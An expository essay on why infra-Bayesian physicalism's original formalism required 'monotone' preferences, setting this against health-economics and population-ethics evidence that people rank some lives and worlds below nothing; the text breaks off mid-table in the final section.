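# Preferences that rank some worlds below nothing, and how to model them formally

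## What monotone preferences are, and why a net negative world violates them

A preference is monotone, in the sense used here, if adding observers, experiences or whole worlds never makes things worse. An agent with monotone preferences may value some additions and be indifferent to others, but it never objects to one. Most people seem to object to many additions. For example, someone who pictures a universe containing only prisoners in permanent agony will usually say that an empty universe would be better. A world that somebody judges worse than nothing existing at all is net negative for that person. No world can be net negative for a monotone agent, because every other universe is the empty one plus something.

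Monotonicity in this sense differs from the properties of the same name in economics and voting theory. In economics, it is the assumption that more of a good is never worse, and it concerns things people already want. In voting theory, it requires that ranking a candidate higher on some ballots never makes that candidate lose.

The clash matters because of infra-Bayesian physicalism, a mathematical theory of agents that the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published in 2021. The theory covers ideal reasoners that understand themselves as parts of the physical universe, and in its first version all of them had monotone preferences. Kosoy told the podcast host Daniel Filan, in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), that this requirement was "the weirdest and most controversial, unclear thing about the whole framework". *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian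 Physicalism* (2025) revises the theory to remove it. The original puzzle is still worth considering, because a general theory of agents should either allow for the way people rank worlds or explain why it doesn't.

### Losses, histories and what the universe runs

A loss function gives each outcome a number, which the agent tries to keep low. It is a utility function with the sign reversed, and either can represent the same preferences. Adding the same amount to every loss doesn't change how outcomes compare, so the position of zero is arbitrary. "Net negative" therefore means worse than the empty world, and a net negative world can have any number as its loss.

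An agent's history is the sequence of its actions and observations, and it ends when the agent dies. An agent can also exist in several copies, meaning that the same program runs in more than one place, with the same or different histories.

Models of agents differ in what they treat as basic. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the agent in traditional models as separate from its environment, acting on it from the outside and never having to reason about its own parts. Such an agent is called Cartesian, after Descartes and his division of mind from matter. Its own observations are basic, and physics is used only to predict them. In the simplest version, the loss depends only on the agent's own history. Kosoy complained to Filan that such an agent cannot care directly about a person whose suffering it never sees, or make sense of events from before it existed.

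The alternative is to treat the agent as one more physical system. Researchers outside Kosoy's circle are also working on this. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) contrasts "decoupled" agents with embedded ones, which predict their own actions along with their observations because the same universe produces both. Those embedded agents still work with actions and observations. A physicalist agent, in Kosoy and Appel's sense, instead starts from a description of the universe from no particular point of view, looks for where its own program is running, and values outcomes by which computations the universe runs.

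The universe runs, or instantiates, a computation if some part of the physical world depends on the result. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* illustrates this with 7 × 9. Somebody who enters it into a working calculator, works it out in their head, or lays out 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid has made the state of the world depend on the answer. If nothing like this happens anywhere, the universe does not run that computation.

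Experiences fall under the same definition, provided one grants that a mind is a computation. How a particular brain responds to a kiss in a thunderstorm is the output of an enormous calculation, and on this view the experience occurs exactly when the universe runs it. Kosoy's test for the agent itself works the same way. Suppose the agent, on seeing a red room, will lift either its left hand or its right. If the world would look different depending on which hand the program picks, then the universe contains the agent looking at a red room. If the world would look the same either way, there is no ground for thinking that it does. (In between, the two versions of the world may overlap in part, and the computation then runs with some probability.)

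One consequence, Kosoy argues, is that the number of identical copies of a program is not well defined. Kosoy asked Filan to imagine two servers in different rooms running the same program on the same input. The servers are moved into one room, then replaced with a single machine that computes every byte twice to guard against errors from cosmic rays, or one that just has thicker wires. There is no clear point at which two copies become one. Copies with different histories can be counted, because a universe that runs the agent in a red room and also in a green room contains two distinct copies. So when we ask whether an extra copy makes things worse, that copy must have a history that no existing copy has.

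Infra-Bayesian physicalism combines this picture with an unusual treatment of uncertainty. Instead of the single probability distribution an ordinary Bayesian agent holds over the ways things might be, an infra-Bayesian agent holds a set of distributions and regards none as likelier than another. It chooses the policy with the lowest worst-case expected loss across the set. An operation called the bridge transform turns the agent's beliefs about physics and mathematics into beliefs about which computations the universe runs, and its loss depends on those computations. The loss can be selfish, concerning the agent's own program and the inputs that program receives (a nice bath and tasty food, in Kosoy's example), or it can concern programs that are other people, or one large program that is a whole society. The 2021 version ruled out a loss that increases because the universe runs more computations,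 for reasons that lie in how the bridge transform and worst-case reasoning fit together.

### Longer lives, extra copies, separate worlds

The monotonicity principle requires that an agent never count it as worse when the universe runs more computations, with the results of those computations unchanged. Kosoy drew several odd conclusions from this: the destruction of everything is always the worst outcome, a selfish agent must treat its own death as the worst thing that can happen to it, and an additional copy or world can never be a net loss. These all follow from one inequality in the formalism, although a person thinking informally can accept some and reject others.

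A patient in severe pain would rather die tonight than in a month. For a selfish physicalist agent, dying tonight means that the universe stops running the agent's program on new input, while living another month means more computation. If the agent's preferences are monotone, it never prefers to skip the month, whatever the month contains. This applies only when comparing a life with a continuation of that same life. A monotone agent can still prefer a short happy life to a different life that is long and wretched, since neither contains everything that the other does.

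An extra copy of a person raises different worries. Suppose a machine could start a second instance of someone, identical up to this moment, inside a burning building, while the original goes on with an ordinary afternoon. Nobody's existing life gets worse, so a selfish monotone agent has no objection to the machine and if anything welcomes it. Most people would object, but they could have different reasons. One person might be afraid of turning out to be the copy in the fire, while another might feel no such fear and pity the copy as they would a stranger. Only the objection based on fear requires some idea of which copy "I" will be.

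A disconnected world removes the fear, because no signal ever passes between that world and this one, and nobody here will ever wake up there or learn what happens in it. Someone who still says it would be better if a disconnected world of torture did not exist is judging the world itself. This makes it the purest test of whether a person has a net negative world, but also the furthest from any choice people actually face. Patients and doctors, by contrast, often face the comparison with death.

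An egoist who would choose death over a month of agony violates monotonicity in the case of the longer life, but satisfies it trivially in the case of the disconnected world, because they are indifferent to what happens to anyone else. Someone could also have the opposite preferences, choosing to live through any amount of pain but believing it would be wrong to create a hell anywhere.

The Cartesian model has no comparable difficulty, which arises when an agent values what the universe as a whole contains. A Cartesian loss function can assign any number to any history, including a lower loss to a life that ends early. The extra copy and the disconnected world do not affect the loss, because it depends only on the original agent's history, which they do not change.

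### Two experiences and four outcomes

The smallest example of the conflict has two possible experiences, a pleasant one, G, and a painful one, P. The universe may run either, both or neither, which gives four outcomes. The losses below are invented, but many people would rank the outcomes in the same order.

| Outcome | A typical person's loss |
|---|---|
| G alone | 0.2 |
| Both G and P | 0.4 |
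| Nothing | 0.5 |
| P alone | 0.9 |

This person likes a world with only the pleasant experience best. A world with both experiences is somewhat worse but still better than an empty one, and a world with only the painful experience is by far the worst. Monotonicity imposes four inequalities on the numbers assigned to these worlds, one for each way of adding a single experience. L stands for the loss.

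| Addition | What monotonicity requires | This person's numbers | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| G added to nothing | L(nothing) ≥ L(G) | 0.5 and 0.2 | Yes |
| P added to nothing | L(nothing) ≥ L(P) | 0.5 and 0.9 | No |
| P added to G | L(G) ≥ L(both) | 0.2 and 0.4 | No |
| G added to P | L(P) ≥ L(both) | 0.9 and 0.4 | Yes |

Both failures come from adding P, but only P alone is a net negative world. G with P is still better than nothing (0.4, against 0.5 for nothing), though the person considers it slightly worse than G alone. Monotonicity forbids that too, so it is a stronger demand than the absence of net negative worlds. Somebody who moved P alone down from 0.9 to 0.5 would no longer rank any world below nothing, but would still violate monotonicity by preferring G without P to G with P. To satisfy it, this person would have to rank pain alone as no worse than nothing, and pleasure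 with pain as at least as good as pleasure alone.

Going from G alone to G and P together can represent adding a copy in pain or adding a world with pain in it. It can also represent a longer life, but only loosely, because a painful month that follows a pleasant one includes memories of the pleasant one, so strictly it is a different computation from P on its own.

Kosoy explained the principle to a puzzled reader with a similar example. A selfish agent cares about just two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room, and has no memory, so it cannot experience going from one to the other. The same four inequalities follow, so running neither program must be the worst case and running both must be the best. (The list of four outcomes is a simplification, because the results of different programs can depend on one another.) The reader had thought the principle set a baseline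 to which the agent then adds its real values. Kosoy replied that there is no baseline, just an inequality that the finished loss function has to satisfy. The requirement seems harmless when the rooms differ only in colour, but if the red room is a torture chamber, it becomes P.

A monotone agent can still tell pleasure from pain. None of the four inequalities compares G alone with P alone, so the agent can value them as differently as it likes and go to great lengths to replace P with G. But it cannot count P as worse than P's absence. Of the 24 strict rankings of the four outcomes, only two are monotone. Each puts the outcome with neither experience last and the outcome with both first, and they differ only in whether G or P comes second. If ties are allowed, the agent can also be wholly indifferent to P, which is the closest it can get to disliking that P exists. Filan put the point to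 Kosoy using two programs, one a happy man with a fun life and the other an unfortunate person who wishes not to exist. The agent cannot want the universe to run the first and want it not to run the second. Kosoy agreed that a preference against running a program is "not really allowed".

Monotone preferences can lead an agent to accept a terrible addition to the world for the sake of a trivial good. *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* describes an agent that is offered a deal: if it creates a new person and tortures him for a hundred years, a child gets an ice cream. The essay derives the agent's acceptance from its pessimism about the parts of the universe it has not observed, but monotonicity alone is enough. As long as the torture displaces nothing else of value, adding it cannot raise the agent's loss, and the ice cream lowers the loss if the agent cares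 about ice cream at all, so the agent accepts.

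## Evidence that people rank some lives below death and some worlds below nothing

Few people would let a stranger be tortured for a hundred years so that a child could have ice cream. But someone might refuse just to avoid causing the torture, without thinking that the world is worse with the tortured man in it than without him. Better evidence has to isolate that comparison. Health economists have collected a lot of evidence about people's own lives, because they need to know which states of health people consider worse than being dead. The evidence on whole worlds consists of a handful of experiments, mostly with American internet users, and an old argument among philosophers about creating people.

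### Putting a number on a state worse than death

Health systems often compare treatments by quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as one QALY, a year in poor health usually counts as less, and being dead counts as zero. If people would rather be dead than live in some state of health, the value of that state must therefore be negative. To set these values, researchers ask members of the public about health states defined by a standard questionnaire, the EQ-5D-5L. It covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression, each at five levels from no problems to extreme problems, which makes 3,125 possible states.

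The standard method for finding these values is the composite time trade-off. Janssen, Oppe and colleagues tested it on 121 people in Rotterdam in *Introducing the composite time trade-off* (2013). An interviewer describes a state and asks the respondent to choose between two lives. Life A is some number of years in full health, Life B is ten years in the described state, and both end in death. The interviewer varies the length of Life A until the respondent finds the two lives equally good. Someone who thinks seven healthy years are as good as ten years in the state gives it a value of 7/10, or 0.7.

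This stops working when the respondent would rather die immediately than spend ten years in the state. Life A has shrunk to nothing, and there is no time left to trade. So the interviewer adds ten years of full health to the start of Life B. The respondent now compares x healthy years with a life of ten healthy years followed by ten years in the bad state. *Time to tweak the TTO* derives the value from the point where the two are equally good. If a healthy year is worth 1 and a year in the state is worth U, then

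10 + 10U = x, so U = (x − 10)/10.

A respondent who settles on four healthy years gives the state a value of (4 − 10)/10, or −0.6. They would give up six years of good health to avoid the ten bad years that follow. The lowest possible value is −1, from someone who would rather die today than have ten good years and then the state.

Nobody with normal feelings about good health could answer like this and still have monotone preferences. The twenty-year life contains the ten healthy years and adds to them, so a monotone respondent has to find it at least as good as ten healthy years alone. Ten healthy years, in turn, contain four. Writing L for the loss again, monotonicity requires

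L(4 healthy) ≥ L(10 healthy) ≥ L(10 healthy, then 10 in the state).

The respondent has just judged the first and last of these equally good, so all three must be equally good. Someone with monotone preferences could therefore give this answer only if six extra years of good health were worth nothing to them.

The respondent reached this task only after choosing immediate death over ten years in the state, a choice that involves no healthy years and already violates monotonicity. The violation therefore stands even if one objects that ten healthy years spent dreading what comes next aren't the same as ten carefree ones, so that the longer life doesn't strictly contain the shorter one.

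The formula rests on the doubtful assumptions that the value of the bad years is independent of the good years before them and that distant years matter as much as near ones. *Drop Dead* (2020), a research paper from the Office of Health Economics, points out that negative values have no agreed lower bound and argues that QALY calculations don't need death as an anchor. These are good reasons not to read much into the difference between −0.3 and −0.6, but they don't affect the conflict with monotonicity, which depends only on which life the respondent prefers.

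In Rotterdam, the worst of the ten states that people valued combined moderate problems with self-care and extreme problems with everything else. Its average value was −0.104, but the median was 0, so at least half of the respondents did not put it below death. The answers clustered at 0 and at −1, the lowest value the method allows.

Larger studies have found lower values for the worst state, which has extreme problems on all five dimensions. For *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, Rowen, Mukuria, Nathan and colleagues (2026) interviewed a representative sample of 1,200 adults about 102 states and fitted a model to their answers. According to *EQ-5D population norms for England*, the model gives the worst state a value of −0.567, compared with −0.594 in the UK set from the 1990s and −0.285 in a more recent set for England alone. In the task, −0.567 means giving up between five and six healthy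 years. *The EQ-5D-5L valuation study in Nigeria*, also based on 1,200 interviews, puts the worst state at −0.733.

The share of states valued below zero varies even more. *Valuing health-related quality of life*, the study behind the England set, reports that 5.1% of states are worse than dead, or about 160 of the 3,125, compared with over a third in the older UK set. These are percentages of states, not people. A state can have a positive average value even if a sizeable minority would rather die than live in it.

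### Answers from seriously ill patients

Most people in these interviews are imagining illnesses they have never had. In a survey published in 2016, Emily Rubin, Anna Buehler and Scott Halpern put a simpler question to 180 inpatients at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, all aged 60 or over, who had advanced cancer, serious heart failure or severe lung disease. The patients rated a list of conditions as worse than death, neither better nor worse, a little better, somewhat better or much better. Rubin describes the scale in *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, a blog post for CHIBE, a research centre at the university.

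The Pennsylvania Gazette reported that slightly more than half of seriously ill patients in a survey rated bowel and bladder incontinence as worse than death, and a similar majority said the same of relying on a breathing machine. Majorities also rated being unable to get out of bed, being confused all the time, depending on a feeding tube and needing constant care as equal to or worse than death. But over 70% rated living in a wheelchair as somewhat or much better than death, according to HealthExec's *Survey asks seriously ill patients*.

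A monotone agent can answer "no better than death", since it may be indifferent to more life. Only the answer "worse than death" conflicts with monotonicity, so the results for incontinence and breathing machines are the important ones here.

Medical ethicists accept that people are sometimes right to judge a life worse than death. Fiester's *Surrogate Wars* cites Beauchamp and Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* for the claim that suffering and loss of cognitive capacity can be so severe that death is in a patient's best interests.

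### One unhappy person in an empty universe

Preferences about one's own death are hard to interpret because they also involve the process of dying, the people left behind and whatever the person believes comes next. Comparing a lifeless universe with the same universe containing a single inhabitant avoids most of these complications. Suppose the inhabitant lives for eighty years in constant agony and then dies, having had no family, taught nobody anything and made nothing that anyone will ever enjoy. If it would have been better for the universe to stay lifeless, then a world containing only this person is net negative.

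Philosophers have mostly approached this judgement through the ethics of having children. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, quote a slogan that Jan Narveson coined in 1973: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Few philosophers are also neutral about making miserable people. On the usual view, a couple who could have a happy child does nothing wrong by deciding not to, but would need a very good excuse for knowingly conceiving a child whose whole life will be agony. The procreation asymmetry, which Caviola and colleagues trace to Jeff McMahan's work in 1981, is the general claim that adding a happy person to the world is neutral in itself, while adding an unhappy person is bad.

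Monotone preferences are almost the reverse.

| View | Adding a happy life | Adding a wretched life |
|---|---|---|
| Procreation asymmetry | Neutral | Worse |
| The total of happiness minus suffering is what counts | Better | Worse |
| Neutrality about all new lives | Neutral | Neutral |
| Monotone preferences | Better or neutral | Better or neutral |

Most of the controversy is about happy lives. Spears (2019), in *The Asymmetry of population ethics*, told participants about a couple considering another child and asked which facts were morally relevant to the decision. Nearly 75% considered both a life full of happiness and a life full of suffering relevant, while 15% considered only the suffering relevant. Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, objects that confounding factors invalidate the experiment and that people can misinterpret their own intuitions.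 *The Sequence Argument Against the Procreation Asymmetry* (2024) argues against the asymmetry on philosophical grounds. But both the asymmetry and its main rival, the view that only total wellbeing counts, imply that a wretched life makes the world worse. A monotone agent has to deny this claim, and close to 90% of Spears's participants considered the child's suffering relevant.

### Experiments on adding people to worlds

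Caviola and colleagues ran nine experiments with 5,776 participants in total. The most direct test of monotonicity used 369 Americans. Some imagined an empty world, and others a world of ten billion people whose lives felt neither good nor bad. They then imagined one person being added, with a life rated either +100 (the greatest bliss imaginable) or −100 (the worst suffering imaginable). Each participant saw one of these four combinations and rated how the world had changed, from 1 (much worse) through 4 (equally good) to 7 (much better). In an earlier experiment, 157 people had rated both additions to a world of one million people with neutral lives.

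| World before the addition | Happy person added | Unhappy person added |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 5.64 (d = 1.41) | 2.38 (d = 1.51) |
| One million neutral people | 5.06 (d = 1.07) | 3.08 (d = 0.75) |
| Ten billion neutral people | 4.74 (d = 0.69) | 3.14 (d = 0.87) |

The effect size, d, is the distance between the average answer and the scale's midpoint, 4, in standard deviations. Psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large.

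At least 70% of the 95 people in this group thought that adding a miserable person to an empty world made it worse. Their average answer was 2.38, with a standard deviation of 1.07. Cantelli's inequality, which limits how much of a distribution can lie far from its mean, implies that no more than 28 of them answered 4 or higher, meaning that they saw nothing wrong with the addition.

Three more experiments tested for a break-even point. The first split 474 participants into two groups. One group considered a world of 1,000 people, some of whom always felt as though they were falling in love while the rest felt as though they were being tortured. Asked what percentage would have to be happy for this world to be better than no world, they answered about 76% on average. The other group considered a world in which everyone alternated between the two feelings, and on average they wanted the happy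 feelings to take up about 75% of the time. A monotone respondent who valued happiness at all would need only one happy person out of the 1,000, because the suffering of the other 999 couldn't cancel the gain. By the first group's average answer, a world with 700 people in bliss and 300 in torment is worse than no world.

These numbers depend on how intense the feelings are. When the experimenters made both feelings mild, and participants accepted that the two were equally strong, the averages fell to about 62% of people and 60% of the time. The most common answer was 51%, as one would expect from someone who adds up happiness and subtracts suffering. Such a person still violates monotonicity, because they rank any world with even slightly more suffering than happiness below nothing.

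Two of the other results seem to point the opposite way. In one, Caviola and colleagues asked some participants for the ideal size of a civilisation in which everyone is unhappy, and the median answer was 100 rather than the zero one might expect. They suggest that participants may have wanted humanity to continue for its own sake. Asking how large a civilisation should be may also have discouraged participants from answering zero. But the same participants strongly preferred smaller unhappy civilisations to larger ones (d = 0.91), which no monotone agent would do.

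One group of participants compared a population of 1,000 people at −100 with a population of 2,000, made up of the same people plus another 1,000 at −90, −50 or −10. They tended to favour the larger population, even when the extra people were at −90. This preference is consistent with monotonicity, but participants apparently held it because the extra people raised the average. A separate group compared 1,000 people at +100 with the same people plus another 1,000 at +10, and tended to prefer the smaller population, which violates monotonicity. But when the experimenters asked in the abstract about adding unhappy people who are less unhappy than the current average, participants on average called it bad.

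No independent team seems to have repeated the experiments. The Unjournal commissioned two critical reviews, published in *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*. Stijn Bruers was only weakly confident that people consider adding a happy person as good as adding an unhappy one is bad, and expected the answer to depend heavily on context, such as which other populations were on offer. The other reviewer objected to the "hedonic arithmetic" in the questions, to null results from samples that were too small, and to inferring what "people believe" from averages. These problems are serious for the claim of symmetry, which rests on failing to find a difference. They matter less for the claim that adding an unhappy person makes an empty world worse, because that effect is large and a clear majority of the participants must have shared the judgement.

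### What people were comparing

An answer counts against monotonicity only if the person compared the bad life with its absence and held everything else fixed. This is a weakness of the inpatient survey, because someone who calls life on a breathing machine worse than death might mean only that it would be a terrible loss compared with the life they have now. *Should We Provide Life-Sustaining Treatments to Patients with Permanent Loss of Cognitive Capacities?* warns that people who call a condition worse than death may not mean that patients in that condition would rather be dead.

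The time trade-off is harder to misread because it spells out the alternative. The respondent chooses between ten years in the state and dying now, with no option of a cure. They might still be thinking of other people. Essel, Akweongo and colleagues (2025), in *It Is Better For Me To Die Than To Be Disgraced*, interviewed 28 people in Ghana about why they would prefer death in some states of health, and one reason was the financial burden on themselves and their families. A longer life that uses up a family's savings also makes the family's lives worse, so it is not a pure addition, and even a monotone agent could object to it.

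If burdens on others were the main reason for negative values, though, one would expect trouble with self-care to weigh heavily, because somebody who can't wash or dress needs daily help. In Nigeria it mattered least of the five dimensions, while pain and discomfort mattered most, followed by anxiety and depression. Pain is also the biggest concern in the new UK values, as OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* notes. It also points out that the interviewers ask people to consider their own health from a personal perspective. What people mainly seem to want to avoid is how the state feels. (Their answers might also reflect beliefs about what death is like, which would call for a different explanation.)

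A similar worry applies to the experiments on worlds. In a comment on *The psychology of population ethics*, a reader argued that participants may have judged an unhappy life bad because it would burden others, or a happy life good because it would please the parents. That could well have influenced answers about a world of a million people. But in an empty world there is nobody else to affect, and participants disliked adding an unhappy person even more there.

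Answers also depend on whether the question is about the value of a world or the ethics of creating it. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites a version of the break-even question in which participants decide whether to push a button to create the world. On average they required about 100 happy people for each unhappy one, compared with about three when they judged whether such a world should exist. People are evidently much more reluctant to cause suffering than to accept it as part of a good world. Monotonicity concerns how outcomes compare, so the lower figure is the relevant one, and many worlds still rank below nothing by that measure.

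### How stable the preferences are

Whether people rank a state of health below death can depend on how researchers ask. In *Does context matter?*, participants in Australia, Ireland and the UK chose between states of health, either with no context or as patients in palliative care with three months to live and limited support. With the palliative care context, the share of states ranked worse than death rose from 12.2% to 24.6% in the UK and more than doubled in the other two countries, to 32.5% in Australia and 14.7% in Ireland. Janssen and colleagues describe how, in earlier versions of the time trade-off, respondents gave up more healthy years when researchers put more of them at the start of the longer life. Many people in those studies also rushed through the questions. Even in the face-to-face version, 60% of respondents found it hard to decide when the two lives were equally good.

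Rubin raises her own doubts about the inpatients' answers. Most patients were not in the conditions they rated. People predict their feelings poorly, tend to fix on one feature of a situation and often adapt to things they had expected to find intolerable. The survey asked about one problem at a time, so one patient may have pictured incontinence as an inconvenience and another as part of a general collapse. None of the 180 had any limit on life-sustaining treatment in their medical records, so their answers had not yet led to a recorded decision. They could still have been sincere, because someone can want full treatment now and prefer death to a future on a breathing machine.

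So nobody should treat any particular boundary between tolerable lives and lives worse than death as settled. But monotonicity is the much stronger claim that no such boundary exists. If people adapt to incontinence, that removes only one state from those ranked below death. To save monotonicity, adaptation would have to remove every such state, including extreme pain combined with extreme depression and the loss of all normal activities. Rowen and colleagues let participants flag answers they would reconsider and excluded those answers, and the worst state was still valued far below zero.

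In the experiment with 2,000 unhappy people, Caviola and colleagues told half of the participants to follow their gut reaction and the other half to think hard. Across happy and unhappy populations together, thinking hard made participants pay more attention to total happiness and suffering and less to the average. For unhappy populations alone, the shift was in the same direction, towards counting extra sufferers as bad, but it was not statistically significant. This is some evidence that objecting to added suffering is not just a reflex, since one would expect reflection to weaken a reflex.

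### Whether existence can be worse than never existing

Some philosophers would say that the question participants answered has no answer. John Broome argues that existing can't be worse for a person than never existing. If it were, never existing would have been better for that person, but if they had never existed, there would have been nobody for it to be better for. Krister Bykvist agrees that nothing has any value for a person who doesn't exist, not even neutral value, so no one can be better or worse off for having been created.

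Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz think existing can be worse for a person than never existing, even though it doesn't follow that the person would have been better off if they had never existed. They imagine a guardian angel who cares only about one person and must choose whether that person will ever live. If the life would contain nothing but torture, the angel would choose, for the person's sake, that they never be born.

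This dispute matters only for people who might never exist, so it does not affect the evidence about death. A patient who would rather die tonight than live another ten years exists in both outcomes and is comparing a shorter life with a longer one.

Even there, Broome's argument doesn't establish monotonicity. It concerns what is worse for the person who would be created, whereas monotonicity concerns how an agent ranks outcomes. An agent can rank a universe with one tortured inhabitant below an empty universe without believing that the empty universe is better for anybody. To rule this out, one also has to hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. Together, the two claims imply that adding a wretched life doesn't make an outcome worse, as monotonicity requires, and this may be the most direct philosophical argument for that conclusion. They also imply that adding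 a happy life doesn't make an outcome better.

Most philosophers who notice the implication for wretched lives take it as a reason to give up some claim. On Bykvist's view, a life can be bad for the person who lives it even if it isn't worse for them than never existing, and that badness can count against creating it. Jacob Nebel, as summarised by Caviola and colleagues, defends the view that a person can be worse off for coming into existence with a bad life but can't be better off for coming into existence with a good one. Combined with the claim that an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone, this view implies the procreation asymmetry.

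The remaining option is to call a wretched life and no life incomparable, so that neither outcome is better and they aren't equally good. An agent who thinks this doesn't count the extra life as worse, so it never objects to it. But such an agent can't have a loss function over these outcomes, because a loss function assigns each outcome a number, and any two numbers can be compared. Participants in the empty-world experiment could answer that the question made no sense or that they didn't know, but only seven, fewer than 2%, did. Caviola and colleagues acknowledge that someone who thought the outcomes incomparable might have understood the question and found no suitable answer to tick.

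## How a theory of physical agents came to require monotone preferences

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), Kosoy and Appel were trying to solve a problem about learning. The monotonicity principle came from their mathematics, not from a view about suffering or death, and they called the result "an odd state of affairs".

### Finding an agent in a physical world

The laws of physics describe particles and fields, but they don't specify which lump of matter is the agent or what its camera shows. A Cartesian agent therefore has to add what Kosoy and Appel call bridge rules, which translate physical states into the agent's observations and its decisions into physical events. These rules are complicated, and they give the agent's point of view a special status that leads to strange beliefs.

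Kosoy gave Filan the example of someone throwing a towel over an AI's camera, so that every pixel goes black. The AI might suspect that a constant of nature changes whenever all the pixels are black. No physicist would take this seriously, because a towel on a camera is very complicated to describe in terms of particles and has no special place in physics. But "all pixels black" is very simple to describe in terms of the AI's observations, so an agent that looks for simple hypotheses about its observations will find this one quite plausible.

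Kosoy and Appel's agent has no bridge rules. To find its own program, it needs to work out which programs a physical universe runs, and it does this with the bridge transform.

The agent's values depend on the procedure too. A loss function about tennis balls would stop making sense if the agent came to believe a hypothesis that describes the world in terms of quantum fields. Kosoy and Appel instead define the loss over computations, because one can ask which programs a universe runs no matter what it is made of.

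### Which answers the physical facts settle

A computational universe, written γ, is a complete list of answers, with one output for every program. Only one list is correct, but an agent with limited computing power doesn't know which. In one γ, 7 × 9 is 63, and in another it is 42. (Some programs never finish and have no output. Kosoy told Filan that γ can give them one anyway, because the agent will never see any evidence about it.)

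The physical facts rule out some of these lists, and α is the set of computational universes that remain. The universe runs a program exactly when every γ in α gives the same output for it, because that is when something in the physical world depends on the output. Removing members from α can only remove differences in output, so a smaller α means the universe runs more programs.

The pleasant experience G and the painful experience P from the earlier example illustrate this. Suppose each is a program that outputs 0 or 1, and the correct outputs are 1 for G and 0 for P. There are four computational universes, written with G's output first: 00, 01, 10 and 11. The correct one is 10, so α must always include it.

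| α | What the universe runs |
|---|---|
| 00, 01, 10, 11 | Nothing |
| 10, 11 | G alone |
| 00, 10 | P alone |
| 10 | Both G and P |

Four more sets include 10 and represent cases in between. If α consists of 01 and 10, for example, the physical facts determine that the two outputs differ but not what either of them is. The simplified list of four outcomes leaves these cases out, and the argument for monotonicity works without them.

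### Why the agent can't be sure that a program isn't running

The agent starts with beliefs about mathematics and physics together, meaning beliefs about which γ could go with which physical state. The bridge transform adds beliefs about α. When the agent is considering a definite γ and a definite physical state, the transform allows any α that includes γ, as long as the agent thinks every member of α could go with that physical state. (When probabilities are involved, the agent must be able to move probability around among the members of α in any way and still end up with a belief it held to begin with.)

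Suppose a computer is set up to run a program and show its output, 0 or 1, on a screen. The agent doesn't know the output but trusts the screen. If the screen shows 0, the only γ compatible with this physical state is the one in which the output is 0. So α has just one member, and the agent can be certain that the program is running.

Now suppose the screen is broken and stays blank whatever the output is. Both values of γ are compatible with a blank screen, so α can include both, which would mean that the program isn't running. But α can also include only the correct γ, because removing one value doesn't affect whether the other is compatible with the blank screen. So the agent also has to allow that the program is running in some way that the screen doesn't show.

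The same reasoning applies to every program. Proposition 2.4 in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* shows that whenever the transform allows a belief about what the universe runs, it also allows every version of that belief in which the universe runs more. In the extreme case, α has a single member and the universe runs every computation. The transform always allows this case, and the paper's proof appendix uses it to show that the transform preserves all of the agent's original beliefs about mathematics and physics.

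The transform also limits probabilities on one side only. Suppose a lamp comes on with a probability of 70% if a program outputs 0, and 40% if it outputs 1. By a result of Kosoy and Appel's, the program runs with a probability of at least 30%, the difference between the two, but the agent can't exclude any higher probability, including 100%.

An ordinary Bayesian agent, with a single probability distribution, would be no better off. Kosoy told a reader that the transform then degenerates and "more or less, all programs are always running". The theory needs what economists call Knightian uncertainty, because a program can fail to run only if the agent considers several outputs possible without committing to how likely each one is. If the agent has a fixed probability for each output, moving probability from one output to another produces a distribution that the agent doesn't hold, so α can't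 include both.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls this version of the bridge transform liberal, to distinguish it from the conservative one that it proposes as a replacement.

### What a closer look might reveal

Kosoy and Appel left so much open because they wanted an agent's beliefs about what the universe runs to become more precise as its hypotheses become more informative. An agent can refine a hypothesis by ruling out some of its possibilities or by describing the world in more detail. Under the transform, ruling out possibilities never introduces a new possibility about what is running (Proposition 2.9). Any conclusion the agent reaches from a more detailed description is also one that the rougher description already allowed (Proposition 2.10).

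The computer with the broken screen shows why this makes it impossible to be sure that a program isn't running. An agent that describes the computer only by what is on its screen finds no trace of the program's output. Suppose the agent then adds the processor's temperature to its description, and the processor gets hotter when the output is 1 than when it is 0. The physical state now depends on the output, so the program is certainly running. This would have contradicted an earlier conclusion that the program wasn't running, but the agent had left both possibilities open, so the added detail only rules one out.

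Not all detail has this effect. If the temperature varied at random and had nothing to do with the output, including it would not change the agent's beliefs about the program. But the agent can't know in advance which details will matter.

A physicalist agent also never knows that a description is complete. Kosoy pointed out to Filan that even a description in terms of quantum fields might be a rough summary of something smaller, which could "encode lots of suffering humans". Most people would dismiss this as extremely unlikely, but the agent can't, because the bridge transform leaves the possibility open without assigning it a probability.

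### What worst-case reasoning does to the loss

An infra-Bayesian agent judges each policy by the worst distribution it considers possible, so it can't dismiss hidden suffering as improbable. If it would prefer a program not to run, then, as Kosoy told Filan, "the worst case is always that it runs", whatever the agent does.

Proposition 3.1 makes this exact. Take any loss function L, monotone or not, and replace the loss of each outcome with the highest loss that the universe could reach from there by running more computations, or none. The result is the monotone envelope of L, written M here:

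M(α) = the highest value of L(α′), for any α′ contained in α.

(The correct γ stays fixed, so α′ has to include it too.) If a set of beliefs leaves open the possibility of more computations, L and M give the same worst-case expected loss. This is because whenever one belief in the set gives some probability to an outcome, another belief moves that probability to the worst outcome that extra computations could produce, and the agent plans for the second belief. M is always monotone, because a larger α contains more sets from which to take the highest loss. Kosoy and Appel concluded that one might as well require the loss function to be monotone in the first place.

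For the typical person's losses, the calculation goes as follows.

| Outcome | Original loss | What could be running, at most and at least | Loss in the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | Nothing, G alone, P alone or both | 0.9 |
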